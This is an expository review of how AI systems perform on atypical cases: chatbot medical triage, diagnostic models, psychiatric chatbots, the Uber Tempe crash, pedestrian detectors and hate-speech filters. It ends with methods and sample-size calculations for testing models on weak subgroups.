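### Was the asthma patient atypical?

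The patient with asthma, described as a man in some versions and a woman in others, was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of an inhaler. The patient's breathing test result was 62% of its usual best, and carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised, a sign that the lungs may be starting to fail. The researchers considered this an emergency. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health noted warning signs but described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

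The patient with ketoacidosis was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was thirsty, urinating often and slightly nauseated. These are textbook symptoms. In one of its mistaken responses, ChatGPT Health correctly suggested early or mild ketoacidosis but still advised a doctor's appointment within a day or two.

In the mistaken responses that the supplement quotes, the chatbot had a good idea of what was wrong but misjudged the urgency. None of the six emergencies in the test lacked its usual symptoms the way a painless heart attack does. The lead author's explanation, in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), is that the tool struggled where the danger was not immediately obvious.

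Whether these patients were atypical depends on the category we have in mind. Someone who wheezes and gets little relief from an inhaler is a typical asthma patient but a less typical emergency, since most people imagine an emergency as someone gasping or unconscious. A chatbot that has learned what emergencies usually look like could therefore recognise the asthma but not that the patient needs emergency care.

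An overly high threshold for emergencies would explain the asthma results, but not the chatbot's advice on harmless complaints. When patients could safely stay at home, only 35% of its responses said so, and the rest sent them to a doctor. When the description gave no measurements, it sent them to a doctor 95% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that both mistakes could arise because training data contain few very mild or very severe cases. That is possible, but the chatbot made no mistakes on stroke and meningitis, which are also severe.

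### The answer format and the missing measurements

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people usually use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. It also said that it continually updates the model. The objection about usage has some force, because the study's prompt told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

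Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered. They gave one version of each of the 60 descriptions to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These were the results for the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis:

| What the models received | How they answered | Under-triaged |
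|---|---|---|
| The original description and instructions | A letter with an explanation | 17% |
| The same facts in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| The same facts in a patient's words | One letter only | 21% |

With the original format, all the errors concerned the asthma patient without measurements. The 50% for free text partly reflects how the answers were scored. Two language models acting as judges had to turn each answer into a letter, and every answer they marked as too low became a C, "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, or to go to an emergency department if a blood test was high or no test was available. The scale has no letter for "today", so the judges chose C.

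Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't fully separate the advice from the scoring, because the models wrote a new answer in each format. Free text also doesn't always produce worse scores. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. They also did not test ChatGPT Health, which made only one error on the four emergency descriptions in the version they used.

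The emergency label on the asthma case is open to dispute. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team, who did not know the other judges' scores, did not agree that the patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. Ramaswamy and colleagues justify the label by the patient's raised carbon dioxide, weak breathing test and low oxygen. But the version without measurements omits all three and keeps the label. That version accounts for 15 of the chatbot's 28 asthma errors, so the chatbot lost marks partly for not acting on measurements it was not given.

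A good clinician who lacked those measurements would ask for them. About 60% of the free answers in the re-analysis made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question, but neither test allowed the patient to reply. A reply could matter a great deal for atypical patients, since a question about sweating or jaw pain might reveal a heart attack that the first message did not suggest. Real conversations also bring difficulties. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a trial where members of the public supplied the information and accuracy fell sharply.

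The models' stated confidence did not help identify their errors. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference was no longer significant when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers about the same patient. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

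The triage results give some reason to worry about patients who are in danger but look fairly well, but they provide hardly any evidence about patients who lack the usual symptoms. The results also cover models from early 2026. Companies have since released stronger models, which may not have the same error rates as GPT-5.4 or ChatGPT Health's original model.

### Success on the hardest published cases

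Language models do very well on the cases that medical journals publish as puzzles, which suggests that they can recognise more than textbook patients. *The New England Journal of Medicine* has published difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital for a century, each with an expert's reasoning about the diagnosis. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) describe CaBot, which they built to reason through these cases as the expert does. They note that the series favours rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones.

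CaBot gives a language model two similar cases from a library of more than 6,000, then lets it search about 1.6 million summaries of medical papers. Five physicians compared its discussions with those of the original experts without knowing which was which. They identified the author correctly in only 26% of trials and rated CaBot higher for its diagnosis and reasoning.

The researchers also tried CaBot on 72 patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose doctors cannot find out what is wrong. Using GPT-5.4 and only the referral letter, CaBot named the right broad category of disease for 69% of them and put the right diagnosis first for 49%. For 46 of the patients, however, the "right" diagnosis was only the network's best guess. Among 26 patients whose letters did not already mention the diagnosis, CaBot named the right category for 38% and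 put the right diagnosis first for 23%. Even 23% is impressive, because many doctors had been unable to diagnose these patients.

These results suggest that language models know more than the typical form of each disease. Shikino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4, the model they tested, included the right diagnosis among its first five for 81% of published cases from another Japanese hospital. That is nearly twice its 44% on their atypical cases, although the patients were different.

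Part of the explanation may be that a published case contains much more information than a first visit to a doctor. By the time a journal prints it, someone has ordered the tests that matter and removed many irrelevant details. When Buckley and colleagues revealed cases to OpenAI's o3 step by step, the model listed the right diagnosis in only 27% of cases after the first step. Its accuracy rose by 28 percentage points by the fifth step.

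Anyone who reads one of these cases also knows that the obvious diagnosis is probably wrong. A model that looks for a different one will usually score higher, but the same habit would cause many false alarms on an ordinary ward. High scores on published puzzles therefore show that a model can identify many unusual forms of disease, but not that it will do so when nothing in the conversation suggests a puzzle.

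### When a typical answer harms an unusual patient

In the tests so far, models had to recognize a familiar illness from an unusual description. A chatbot that gives mental health support may face a different problem, because the same message can need different answers for different people. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) argues that language models produce answers suited to a typical user, which can harm psychiatric patients who interpret them in unusual ways.

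The main example is a user who writes that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to contact the police or go into hiding would be reasonable for most people, but if the user has paranoid schizophrenia, it could strengthen a delusion because the chatbot would appear to accept that the threat is real.

Garcia and colleagues argue that making a chatbot stick to the truth is not enough, because it has no way to check whether a cartel is after someone. Even if it knew the belief was false, it would still have to decide how to respond. A psychiatrist may acknowledge the patient's fear without endorsing the belief, gently question the belief, or change the subject. The best choice depends on the patient's state at that moment and how much he trusts the person he is talking to.

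Another solution is to train the model further on conversations with psychiatric patients. Garcia and colleagues accept that this would help with well-studied conditions, but patients vary greatly even within a diagnosis. They cite a count of 227 combinations of symptoms that qualify as major depression. They also imagine an anxious woman who is running out of medication in a snowstorm while her partner, who usually calms her, is stuck at work. If a chatbot gives her the standard advice to call her partner, she might feel more alone. It could ask about her situation first, but someone in a crisis may be unable to explain it.

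The cartel example is a convincing warning, but Garcia and colleagues did not measure how often chatbots give such answers. They assume that a model will treat the user as a typical member of the public. Yet paranoia may be quite common among people who tell a therapy chatbot that a cartel is pursuing them, and a model that took the setting into account could respond more carefully.

Their stronger claim, that training can reduce the problem but never remove it, is probably true, but it would also apply to a crisis-line volunteer who knows the caller only through text. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the person in the snowstorm could not have seen a therapist either, so we should compare the chatbot with the help she could get.

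The ChatGPT Health study offers a little evidence on how chatbots respond in a psychiatric crisis. OpenAI designed the product to show a crisis-line message to users at high risk of suicide. The researchers tested this with seven scenarios and 224 responses. In one, the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 responses when the description covered only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included lab results and vital signs. The added measurements should not have changed the patient's need for a crisis line.

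The alerts look more erratic in the full results than in Mount Sinai's announcement, which described them as inverted, appearing more reliably when the risk was lower. An alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not. No alert appeared in four of the seven scenarios.

Garcia and colleagues propose introducing psychiatric chatbots in stages, starting with closely supervised patients who have mild depression or anxiety. A chatbot would move on to other groups only after tests with each, and regulators could withdraw permission if problems appeared. This would limit the harm from early mistakes, but good results in the first stage would reveal little about patients with paranoia, since hardly any of them would have taken part.

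## Does the same failure occur outside medicine?

Software that detects pedestrians or abusive language also does worse on unusual members of those categories. Some of these members are rare in the training data, and some lack a feature that the software relies on. Sometimes the designers assumed that such a case would not arise, as Uber's engineers did with pedestrians crossing a road away from a crossing.

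### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, about 115 metres from the nearest crossing. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator at the wheel. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct what the software did.

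The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects with that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as standing still. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

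| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along that lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
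| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would keep crossing the road. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

The NTSB gives two reasons for the wrong labels. The woman was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, which the system's design did not allow for, and identifying objects is hard for any such system. The bicycle probably made identifying her harder, much as a "chameleon" symptom points a doctor to the wrong disease.

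Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber even trained its operators to watch for them. Someone pushing a bicycle may have been rare in the training data, but the main fault was in the design, since rarity would not explain why the software discarded her earlier positions.

The car could have avoided her without labelling her correctly, because her positions alone showed that something was moving across the road. Similarly, a hospital that gives every breathless older patient an ECG doesn't depend on a nurse suspecting a heart attack. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original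 impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this case.

Several other failures contributed. When the software detected the emergency, the car had about 22 metres left and needed at least 27 to stop at the hardest braking the software allowed. The software delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard for a crash it could no longer prevent.

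Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB called her inattention the probable cause and criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for cutting them from two per car to one. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross, which drugs may have affected.

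### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how often software misses unusual pedestrians, which a single crash can't show. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, they ran eight detectors on street images in which people had labelled the pedestrians. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Only 591 of the 20,115 people labelled by age were children, so the overall miss rate was about 24%, which almost completely hid the higher rate for children.

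The two detectors that missed the fewest adults still missed about 26% of children, five times their rate for adults. At night, the average miss rate across all eight detectors rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults. Skin colour made almost no difference overall.

Children may be harder to detect partly because they look smaller in the image. Li and colleagues found that the people detectors missed tended to be small, but this doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of having few children in the training data. Missing someone in one image is much less serious than a collision, since a car takes many images and may have other sensors.

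Posture also affects detection, even when the posture is common. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. At one confidence setting, the detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people whose legs were apart or bent, as in walking. They missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, 3.0 points more often than people facing the car.

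The detectors' miss rate was also 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with bent arms. Straight arms were three times as common, so rarity can't explain the gap. When something hid a joint in the lower body, the miss rate rose by about 21 points, compared with about 5 for parts of the head. The detectors seem to rely heavily on legs, so a parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs removes an important cue.

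Kneeling people are rare in the data and hard to detect. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, simulated building sites so they could change people's poses and keep everything else the same. Their detector found 54.6% of the standing figures, but about 17 percentage points fewer when the same figures took poses from real footage, such as kneeling.

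A kneeling person takes up less height in an image, but that explains only part of the gap. In a smaller set of 130 figures, the gap was 29 points, and it shrank to 18 or 25 points when the researchers matched the figures' heights, depending on which ones they resized. The researchers had adapted a general-purpose detector to building sites with just 200 construction images, and the gap might be smaller with more.

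The researchers probably made kneeling workers rarer in their data when they filtered out people whose joints the software could not locate reliably. Kneeling and deeply bent workers made up about 2% of the images that remained. Four indirect checks suggested that these workers passed the filter 26% to 66% as often as everyone else, but Agarwal and colleagues did not verify the checks on the discarded images, so the exact loss is uncertain. Many of the discarded images could still have helped train a detector to recognize kneeling workers as people, even if they were useless for training software to locate knees.

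Detectors' performance on wheelchair users is harder to assess because the major driving data sets label them simply as pedestrians, which makes them a likely case of hidden stratification. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed students using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and trained seven detectors on the footage. They scored the detectors by average precision, which accounts for both misses and false detections and is 100% for a perfect detector. The best scores were 72% for people propelling their own wheelchairs and 14% for cane users.

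The detectors mostly confused cane users with other pedestrians, and a car should brake for both, so the low score for cane users is less alarming than it sounds. The wheelchair score shows that detectors can learn to recognise wheelchair users from suitable examples, but not how often an ordinary driving system misses them.

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars has improved. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, tested four recent models at night with a dummy crossing in front of them. At 25 mph, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of the tests, compared with none in similar tests in 2019. When the dummy wore a road worker's high-visibility clothing, some cars did better at night, but in the worst case the system failed to detect the dummy at all.

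An American insurance institute had already found a similar problem with reflective strips. According to The Star's *Car safety tech has ‘blind spot’ for high-vis jackets, study suggests* (2025), two of the three cars the institute tested hit a dummy wearing them. Road workers wear reflective strips so that drivers will see them, but the strips can make them atypical for a car's software and harder for it to recognise. The tests covered cars with a human driver, so the results may not apply to robotaxis.

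### Abuse without slurs, and slurs without abuse

A filter for abusive language can use slurs as a shortcut, much as an X-ray model can use a chest drain. It will then miss messages that insult a group without a slur and flag messages that quote a slur to condemn it.

Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 to test for such mistakes. It consists of 3,728 short English messages, sorted into *functional tests* that each cover one kind of message. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) ran it on four recent language models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

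*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three older language models with HateCheck and averaged their errors over several definitions of hate speech. The table gives the error rates for five of the tests. Only an upper limit is known for tests that were not among a model's twelve worst.

| Kind of message | Correct answer | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
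| Quotes hate speech to condemn it | Not hateful | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Condemns hate speech by referring to it | Not hateful | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Uses a slur that its targets have reclaimed | Not hateful | 71% | Under 24% | 48% |
| Contains an open slur | Hateful | Under 6% | 39% | Under 20% |
| Implies abuse | Hateful | Under 6% | 42% | 29% |

Llama-3's excellent results on implied abuse are weak evidence that it can recognize such abuse, because it also flagged most of the messages that condemned hate speech. The nine tests on which it did worst all consisted of non-hateful messages. A model that flags almost everything will miss very little abuse. Vision-language models similarly scored well on unusual anatomy by always choosing the cautious option. Mistral missed abuse with open slurs almost as often as implied abuse, so the absence of a slur can't be the only reason it missed abuse.

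Some of these errors depend on the definition of hate speech. Llama-3 was wrong about 60% of the time on insults aimed at individuals or at groups that HateCheck does not count as targets of hate speech. A general abuse filter might be right to flag many of those messages.

*SEAHateCheck* (2026), a similar test for Southeast Asian languages, shows a clearer gap between open and implied abuse. Several models were reasonably accurate on explicit hate but much worse on implied insults and on hostility phrased as a question or an opinion. Models without special training often had F1 scores (which combine misses and false alarms) below 0.5 for implied insults and for messages condemning hate speech. Further training raised these scores to between 0.7 and 0.9, so the messages must have contained useful evidence that the models had been missing. Even the trained models had trouble when a message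 mentioned the group in a separate sentence or clause.

Implied abuse lacks the usual cues, such as slurs, while a message that quotes a slur can contain the cue without being abusive. Neither kind of message is necessarily rare. Researchers write or select the messages in a functional test, so the number of each kind in the test doesn't show how common it is online.

Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the same words can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. A filter that receives only the text may not have enough information to distinguish the two uses, like a medical model whose only input is that a 70-year-old woman feels sick. Dialect can cause a similar problem if the people who label the training data don't know that a word is harmless in a particular dialect. They may mark it as abusive, and the model will learn their mistake.

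A platform's rules can also leave some abuse uncovered. If they forbid only slurs and threats, a filter that follows them will allow a polite argument that some group deserves contempt. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests moderation models on this kind of hostility. Better training data won't help with such messages unless the platform also changes its rules.

### Which mistakes get noticed?

A fatal crash is hard to overlook. Investigators reconstructed the Tempe crash to within a fraction of a second, and Uber changed its software before resuming road tests nine months later.

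Most pedestrians whom software misjudges are not hurt, because a driver brakes or the person steps back. Uber's operators had often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, yet until the crash the software still did not account for this. False alarms are easier to notice because the car brakes for no reason. Uber was worried about them, so it delayed emergency braking, which made the car less safe when the danger was real.

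Missed abuse leaves even less evidence. Suppose users post 1,000 abusive messages and a filter catches 800. Of the 200 it misses, users report 20. If the platform counts only the messages the filter caught or users reported, the filter seems to have found 800 out of 820, or 98%, when its real sensitivity is 80%. If the platform then trains a new filter on those 820 messages, it will learn very little about the kinds of abuse the old one missed.

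A missed heart attack can likewise stay out of a hospital's statistics, because the patient's record gives the wrong diagnosis.

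## How can a test reveal failures on atypical cases?

To find out which heart attacks a model misses, a team needs a test set of cases whose correct diagnoses are already known. If the records also show which cases are atypical, the team can count how many of those the model detected. Usually the records don't show this, so the team has to find the subgroups on which the model does poorly before it can measure its performance on them.

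### Searching for weak subgroups

The most direct method is to have an expert list the kinds of case within a class before seeing any of the model's answers, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call *schema completion*. Someone then labels every test case by kind, and the team calculates the model's sensitivity for each kind. A radiologist found the weakness on subtle hip fractures this way. Only the test set needs the extra labels, so the work stays manageable even when the training set is enormous. A professional body could also draw up one list for everyone to use.

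An expert's list leaves out whatever the expert did not think of. A list of the kinds of collapsed lung might cover size and position but omit chest drains, because a drain is a treatment, not a kind of collapsed lung. Lists also go out of date as new treatments leave new marks on images. Harada and colleagues point out that definitions of atypical symptoms may change too, as happened with loss of taste in COVID-19.

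In *error auditing*, an expert reviews the model's misses and false alarms and looks for something they have in common, which is how the radiologist noticed the chest drains. This review can suggest a pattern but not confirm it. To measure how often the model misses patients without a drain, someone also has to label whether a drain is present in the cases it got right. Once those cases were labeled, the model's alarms also proved less reliable for X-rays without a drain, with 60% correct, compared with 90% for X-rays with one.

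Auditing tends to overlook rare subgroups. If a test set has only four patients with an unusual form of a disease and the model misses three, the auditor can easily fail to notice those three among hundreds of other errors. Auditing also can't find patients whose labels are wrong. If a painless heart attack was recorded as "gastritis", a model that answers "gastritis" is scored as correct, and the auditor never sees the case.

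*Slice discovery* methods automate some of this work by sorting the test cases into groups, or slices, and picking out the groups where the model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version using the numbers that the network computes for each image just before its final answer. They applied k-means, a standard clustering method, to these numbers to sort the images of one class into two clusters, and repeated this with three, four and five. Each time, among clusters with more than 100 images, they picked the two whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart.

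Clustering worked rather well for collapsed lungs. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one, so a doctor comparing the two would probably have noticed the drains. It failed for limb X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other.

Clustering of this kind can find a weak subgroup only if the network separates its members from the other examples. Feldman and Zhang's experiments suggest that it often doesn't, because the earlier layers of their network had already moved atypical examples close to ordinary ones. A subgroup of 20 patients would also have been too small to form its own cluster, given the minimum of 100 images.

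Two later methods, GEORGE (2020) and Domino (2022), are still common points of comparison. Both look for groups in a network's internal representations, and Domino uses representations that link images with text. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares a newer method with both of them on data where the weak subgroups are known. For each group a method finds, it counts how many of the ten most likely members come from a known weak subgroup. Those ten can match the subgroup even if the rest of the group doesn't, so the paper also measures how much the whole group overlaps with the subgroup.

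According to *GH-ESD* (2025), most data sets for testing slice discovery contain fairly simple shortcuts, such as a link between the type of bird in a photograph and its background. A method that finds these shortcuts may not work as well in medicine, where it could overlook a model's failures on painless heart attacks.

Clusters can also be hard to interpret, because the program that finds them doesn't show what their members have in common. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by naming the possible subgroups first. Its system, CAPRA, learns to estimate from the image facts that a hospital's records may lack, such as the patient's age band, the camera and the image quality. It calibrates the estimates on a small set of images with full records, then compares the tested model's accuracy across the estimated groups. For retinal photographs, the estimated groups matched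 the recorded ones 83% of the time, compared with less than 38% for two methods that did not name the groups in advance.

CAPRA's guesses are a poor measure of how large a gap is. For the retinal photographs, the gap between groups was 4.9 percentage points with the true records and 19.0 with the guesses. For pictures of skin lesions, it was 33.4 points with the true records and 10.8 with the guesses. Like any list, CAPRA also can't find a subgroup that nobody named. Its categories describe patients, equipment and body sites, not unusual forms of a disease.

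*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) clusters X-rays by how their signal is divided between broad shapes and fine detail, without using the network's internal features. In one collection, a model for detecting fluid around the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.824 in every group defined by age, sex or camera view, but only 0.645 in the worst cluster.

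That worst group seems to be the pool of leftover images from clusters with fewer than ten members, since the paper gives the same AUC for both. So the model does badly on odd-looking images, but the result doesn't show what is odd about them. The model did worse on the leftovers than its average in seven of nine combinations of disease and outside collection, and better in the other two. The method is best suited to problems with scanners and image processing, because a small collapsed lung would hardly change the profile of a whole X-ray.

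Any search through many groups will also turn up some that look bad by luck. If a model misses 10% of cases everywhere, about four in every 100 random groups of 20 cases will still have an error rate of at least 25%. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats the groups a search finds as candidates, not confirmed findings. One search in that paper found a 93% error rate in a group of questions defined by a combination of three properties, but that doesn't show that each property causes errors. A team can guard against luck by searching half of its data and checking the result on the other half.

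### Building the cases

If a test set contains no cases of painless heart attack, searching it cannot reveal that a model does poorly on them, so someone may have to write or collect such cases.

In a *matched pair*, a typical and an atypical patient have the same illness and are otherwise as alike as possible, so a difference in disease can't explain a gap in the model's performance. Matching can also make the estimate of the gap more precise for the same number of cases. Suppose a model gets both patients right in 74 of 100 pairs, only the typical one in 16, only the atypical one in one, and neither in nine. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 23. If the same scores came from 200 unrelated patients, half of them typical and half atypical, the interval would be about 5 to 25.

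A *minimal edit* changes one decisive detail so that the right answer changes too, as in the pairs that Chen and colleagues made for MedEinst. Minimal edits and matched pairs, where the right answer stays the same, catch opposite faults. A model that always answers "heart attack" will pass the matched pairs but get half of the edited cases wrong, while a model that switches its answer at every small difference will do well on the edited cases and badly on the matched pairs.

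Edited cases need careful checking, because changing one sentence can produce a case that makes no medical sense. Four physicians reviewed a sample of MedEinst's pairs and answered seven yes-or-no questions about each, including whether both versions were plausible, whether the edit was small and whether it had left any telltale traces. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

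Atypicality is also a matter of degree, and a test that sorts cases into several grades can show whether accuracy falls gradually or drops sharply at some point. Harada and colleagues note that a standard tool for reviewing possible diagnostic errors already has a scale for rating how typical a case is. The doctors grading the cases should not know what the model answered or whether anyone missed the diagnosis, since hindsight would lead them to rate missed cases as more atypical. Each grade should contain the same diseases, which was not the case in the test of GPT-4 on 25 Japanese cases.

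Invented test cases contain only the oddities their writers thought of. A hospital can collect real cases by taking patients with a confirmed heart attack and looking for a visit in the preceding days that ended with a different diagnosis. If a doctor finds that the heart attack had probably begun by that visit, the notes from it become a test case.

Such a collection is biased because it includes only patients whose heart attacks doctors missed. The doctors therefore score zero on it, and a model that gets a third of the cases right looks much better than they do. The hospital can correct this by adding atypical patients whose doctors recognised the heart attack at the first visit.

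### A test grid for heart attacks

A tester can choose cases by combining the four kinds of feature that Harada and colleagues describe: primary, suggestive, uncommon and chameleon. Their review gives heart attack examples of the first three but none of chameleon features, which are the classic signs of another disease. Vomiting with a burning pain in the upper abdomen can serve as one, since it suggests gastritis. Each kind of feature can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and seven of these make a manageable test.

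| Features present | Heart attack | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Crushing chest pain | Chest pain from a strained muscle |
| Primary and chameleon | Chest pain, burning upper abdomen and vomiting | Acid reflux with pain behind the breastbone and vomiting |
| Suggestive | Sudden fluid in the lungs | Fluid in the lungs after missed kidney dialysis |
| Suggestive and uncommon | Sudden fluid in the lungs and throat discomfort | Fluid in the lungs after missed dialysis, with a sore throat |
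| Uncommon | Throat discomfort | Throat infection |
| Uncommon and chameleon | Throat discomfort, burning upper abdomen and vomiting | Gastritis with acid reaching the throat |
| Chameleon | Burning upper abdomen and vomiting | Gastritis |

Four of the rows are the high-risk patterns from the review. The row with chest pain and stomach symptoms is included because clinicians were slow to recognise heart attacks in the younger women, even though they had chest pain. The last row covers the patient who looks like a typical case of a disease they don't have.

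Each patient needs two versions of the text. The first gives only the story. For a 68-year-old with discomfort in the throat, the right answer at that stage is to get an ECG and a troponin test immediately. "Heart attack" would be the wrong answer, because most such patients probably have something else. The second adds the test results, and the model then has to give a diagnosis. In the last row, the patient with the heart attack and the patient with gastritis may have identical stories, and a good model would order the tests for both.

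Some rows differ in only one kind of feature, so comparing them can suggest why a model failed. If a model orders the tests for 18 of 20 heart attack patients with throat discomfort alone, but for only 8 of 20 who also have burning pain and vomiting, the stomach symptoms probably misled it. If it does badly in every row without chest pain, it probably relies on chest pain too much.

The patients' age, sex and other illnesses should be the same in every row. The team can then repeat the whole grid with a different patient, such as a 45-year-old woman, because Custers and colleagues found that doctors give considerable weight to a patient's background.

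Harada and colleagues intend their scheme for describing cases and warn against using it as a numerical score, so treating the rows as steps on a scale of difficulty would be a mistake. To estimate a model's sensitivity in a particular hospital, the team would also have to weight each row's result by that row's share of the hospital's heart attacks.

### Why the look-alikes matter

Like the tests of unusual anatomy, a test of atypical emergencies must also include ordinary patients, in this case people who aren't having an emergency. Without them, a model that always answers "emergency" would score 100%.

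Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the sensitivity gives a simple score that accounts for both groups. The model that labels every case an emergency scores 100 − 100 = 0. A model that flags 85 of 100 atypical emergencies and 20 of 100 look-alikes scores 85 − 20 = 65. This score treats a missed heart attack as no worse than a needless ECG, which few doctors would accept. It is usually better to decide what false-alarm rate the hospital can tolerate, set each model's threshold to produce that rate, and compare the models' sensitivities.

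The non-cases have to resemble the cases. Almost any model can tell a painless heart attack from a sprained ankle, so a test with such easy non-cases would overstate the model's specificity. The texts should also match in length and style. If the heart attack cases come from published case reports and the non-cases from a template, a model could separate them without any medical knowledge.

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, propose a standard procedure for such tests. They say evaluators should report accuracy separately for emergencies, non-emergencies and cases that patients can treat at home. Evaluators should also report how safe the advice is and how strongly a program tends to overtriage, meaning to rate patients as more urgent than they are. A program that sends everyone to hospital would do badly on the overtriage measure.

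### How many cases are enough?

If a model detects eight of ten atypical heart attacks, its sensitivity in the test is 80%, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be very different. A common way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share detected, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

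| Detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 36 of 45 | 66% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |

A test with only ten atypical heart attacks can leave unclear whether the model misses half of all such cases or hardly any. The hip-fracture test had 38 subtle fractures, and a measured sensitivity of about 90% on that many cases is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 76% to 96%.

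Kopka and Feufel recommend calculating in advance how many written cases are needed and using at least 45. They chose 45 because one person can write and enter that many in a reasonable time, and they say there is no evidence on the best number. Forty-five is too few for studying a subgroup, since all of them would have to be atypical to give an interval even as narrow as the one in the table.

Comparing two sensitivities takes more cases than most people expect. To tell a sensitivity of 90% on typical cases from 80% on atypical ones, the approximate number needed in each group is

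n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Typical cases are easier to find, so a test can include more of them, and with 1,000 typical cases about 135 atypical ones would be enough. Testing only whether the model's sensitivity falls below a fixed standard of 90% takes about 86 atypical cases if its true sensitivity is 80%.

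In a hospital where a tenth of heart attacks are atypical, a team would need records of about 1,960 heart attacks to find 196 atypical ones, so it makes more sense to seek out atypical patients deliberately. The grid also needs many cases, because with only 20 heart attacks in each row, it can reliably detect only a very large drop, from 90% to about 50%.

Variants of one patient add little to the sample. If the answers to m variants have a correlation of r, they provide about as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent cases. The ChatGPT Health study used 16 variants of each description, which would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent cases if the correlation were 0.9.

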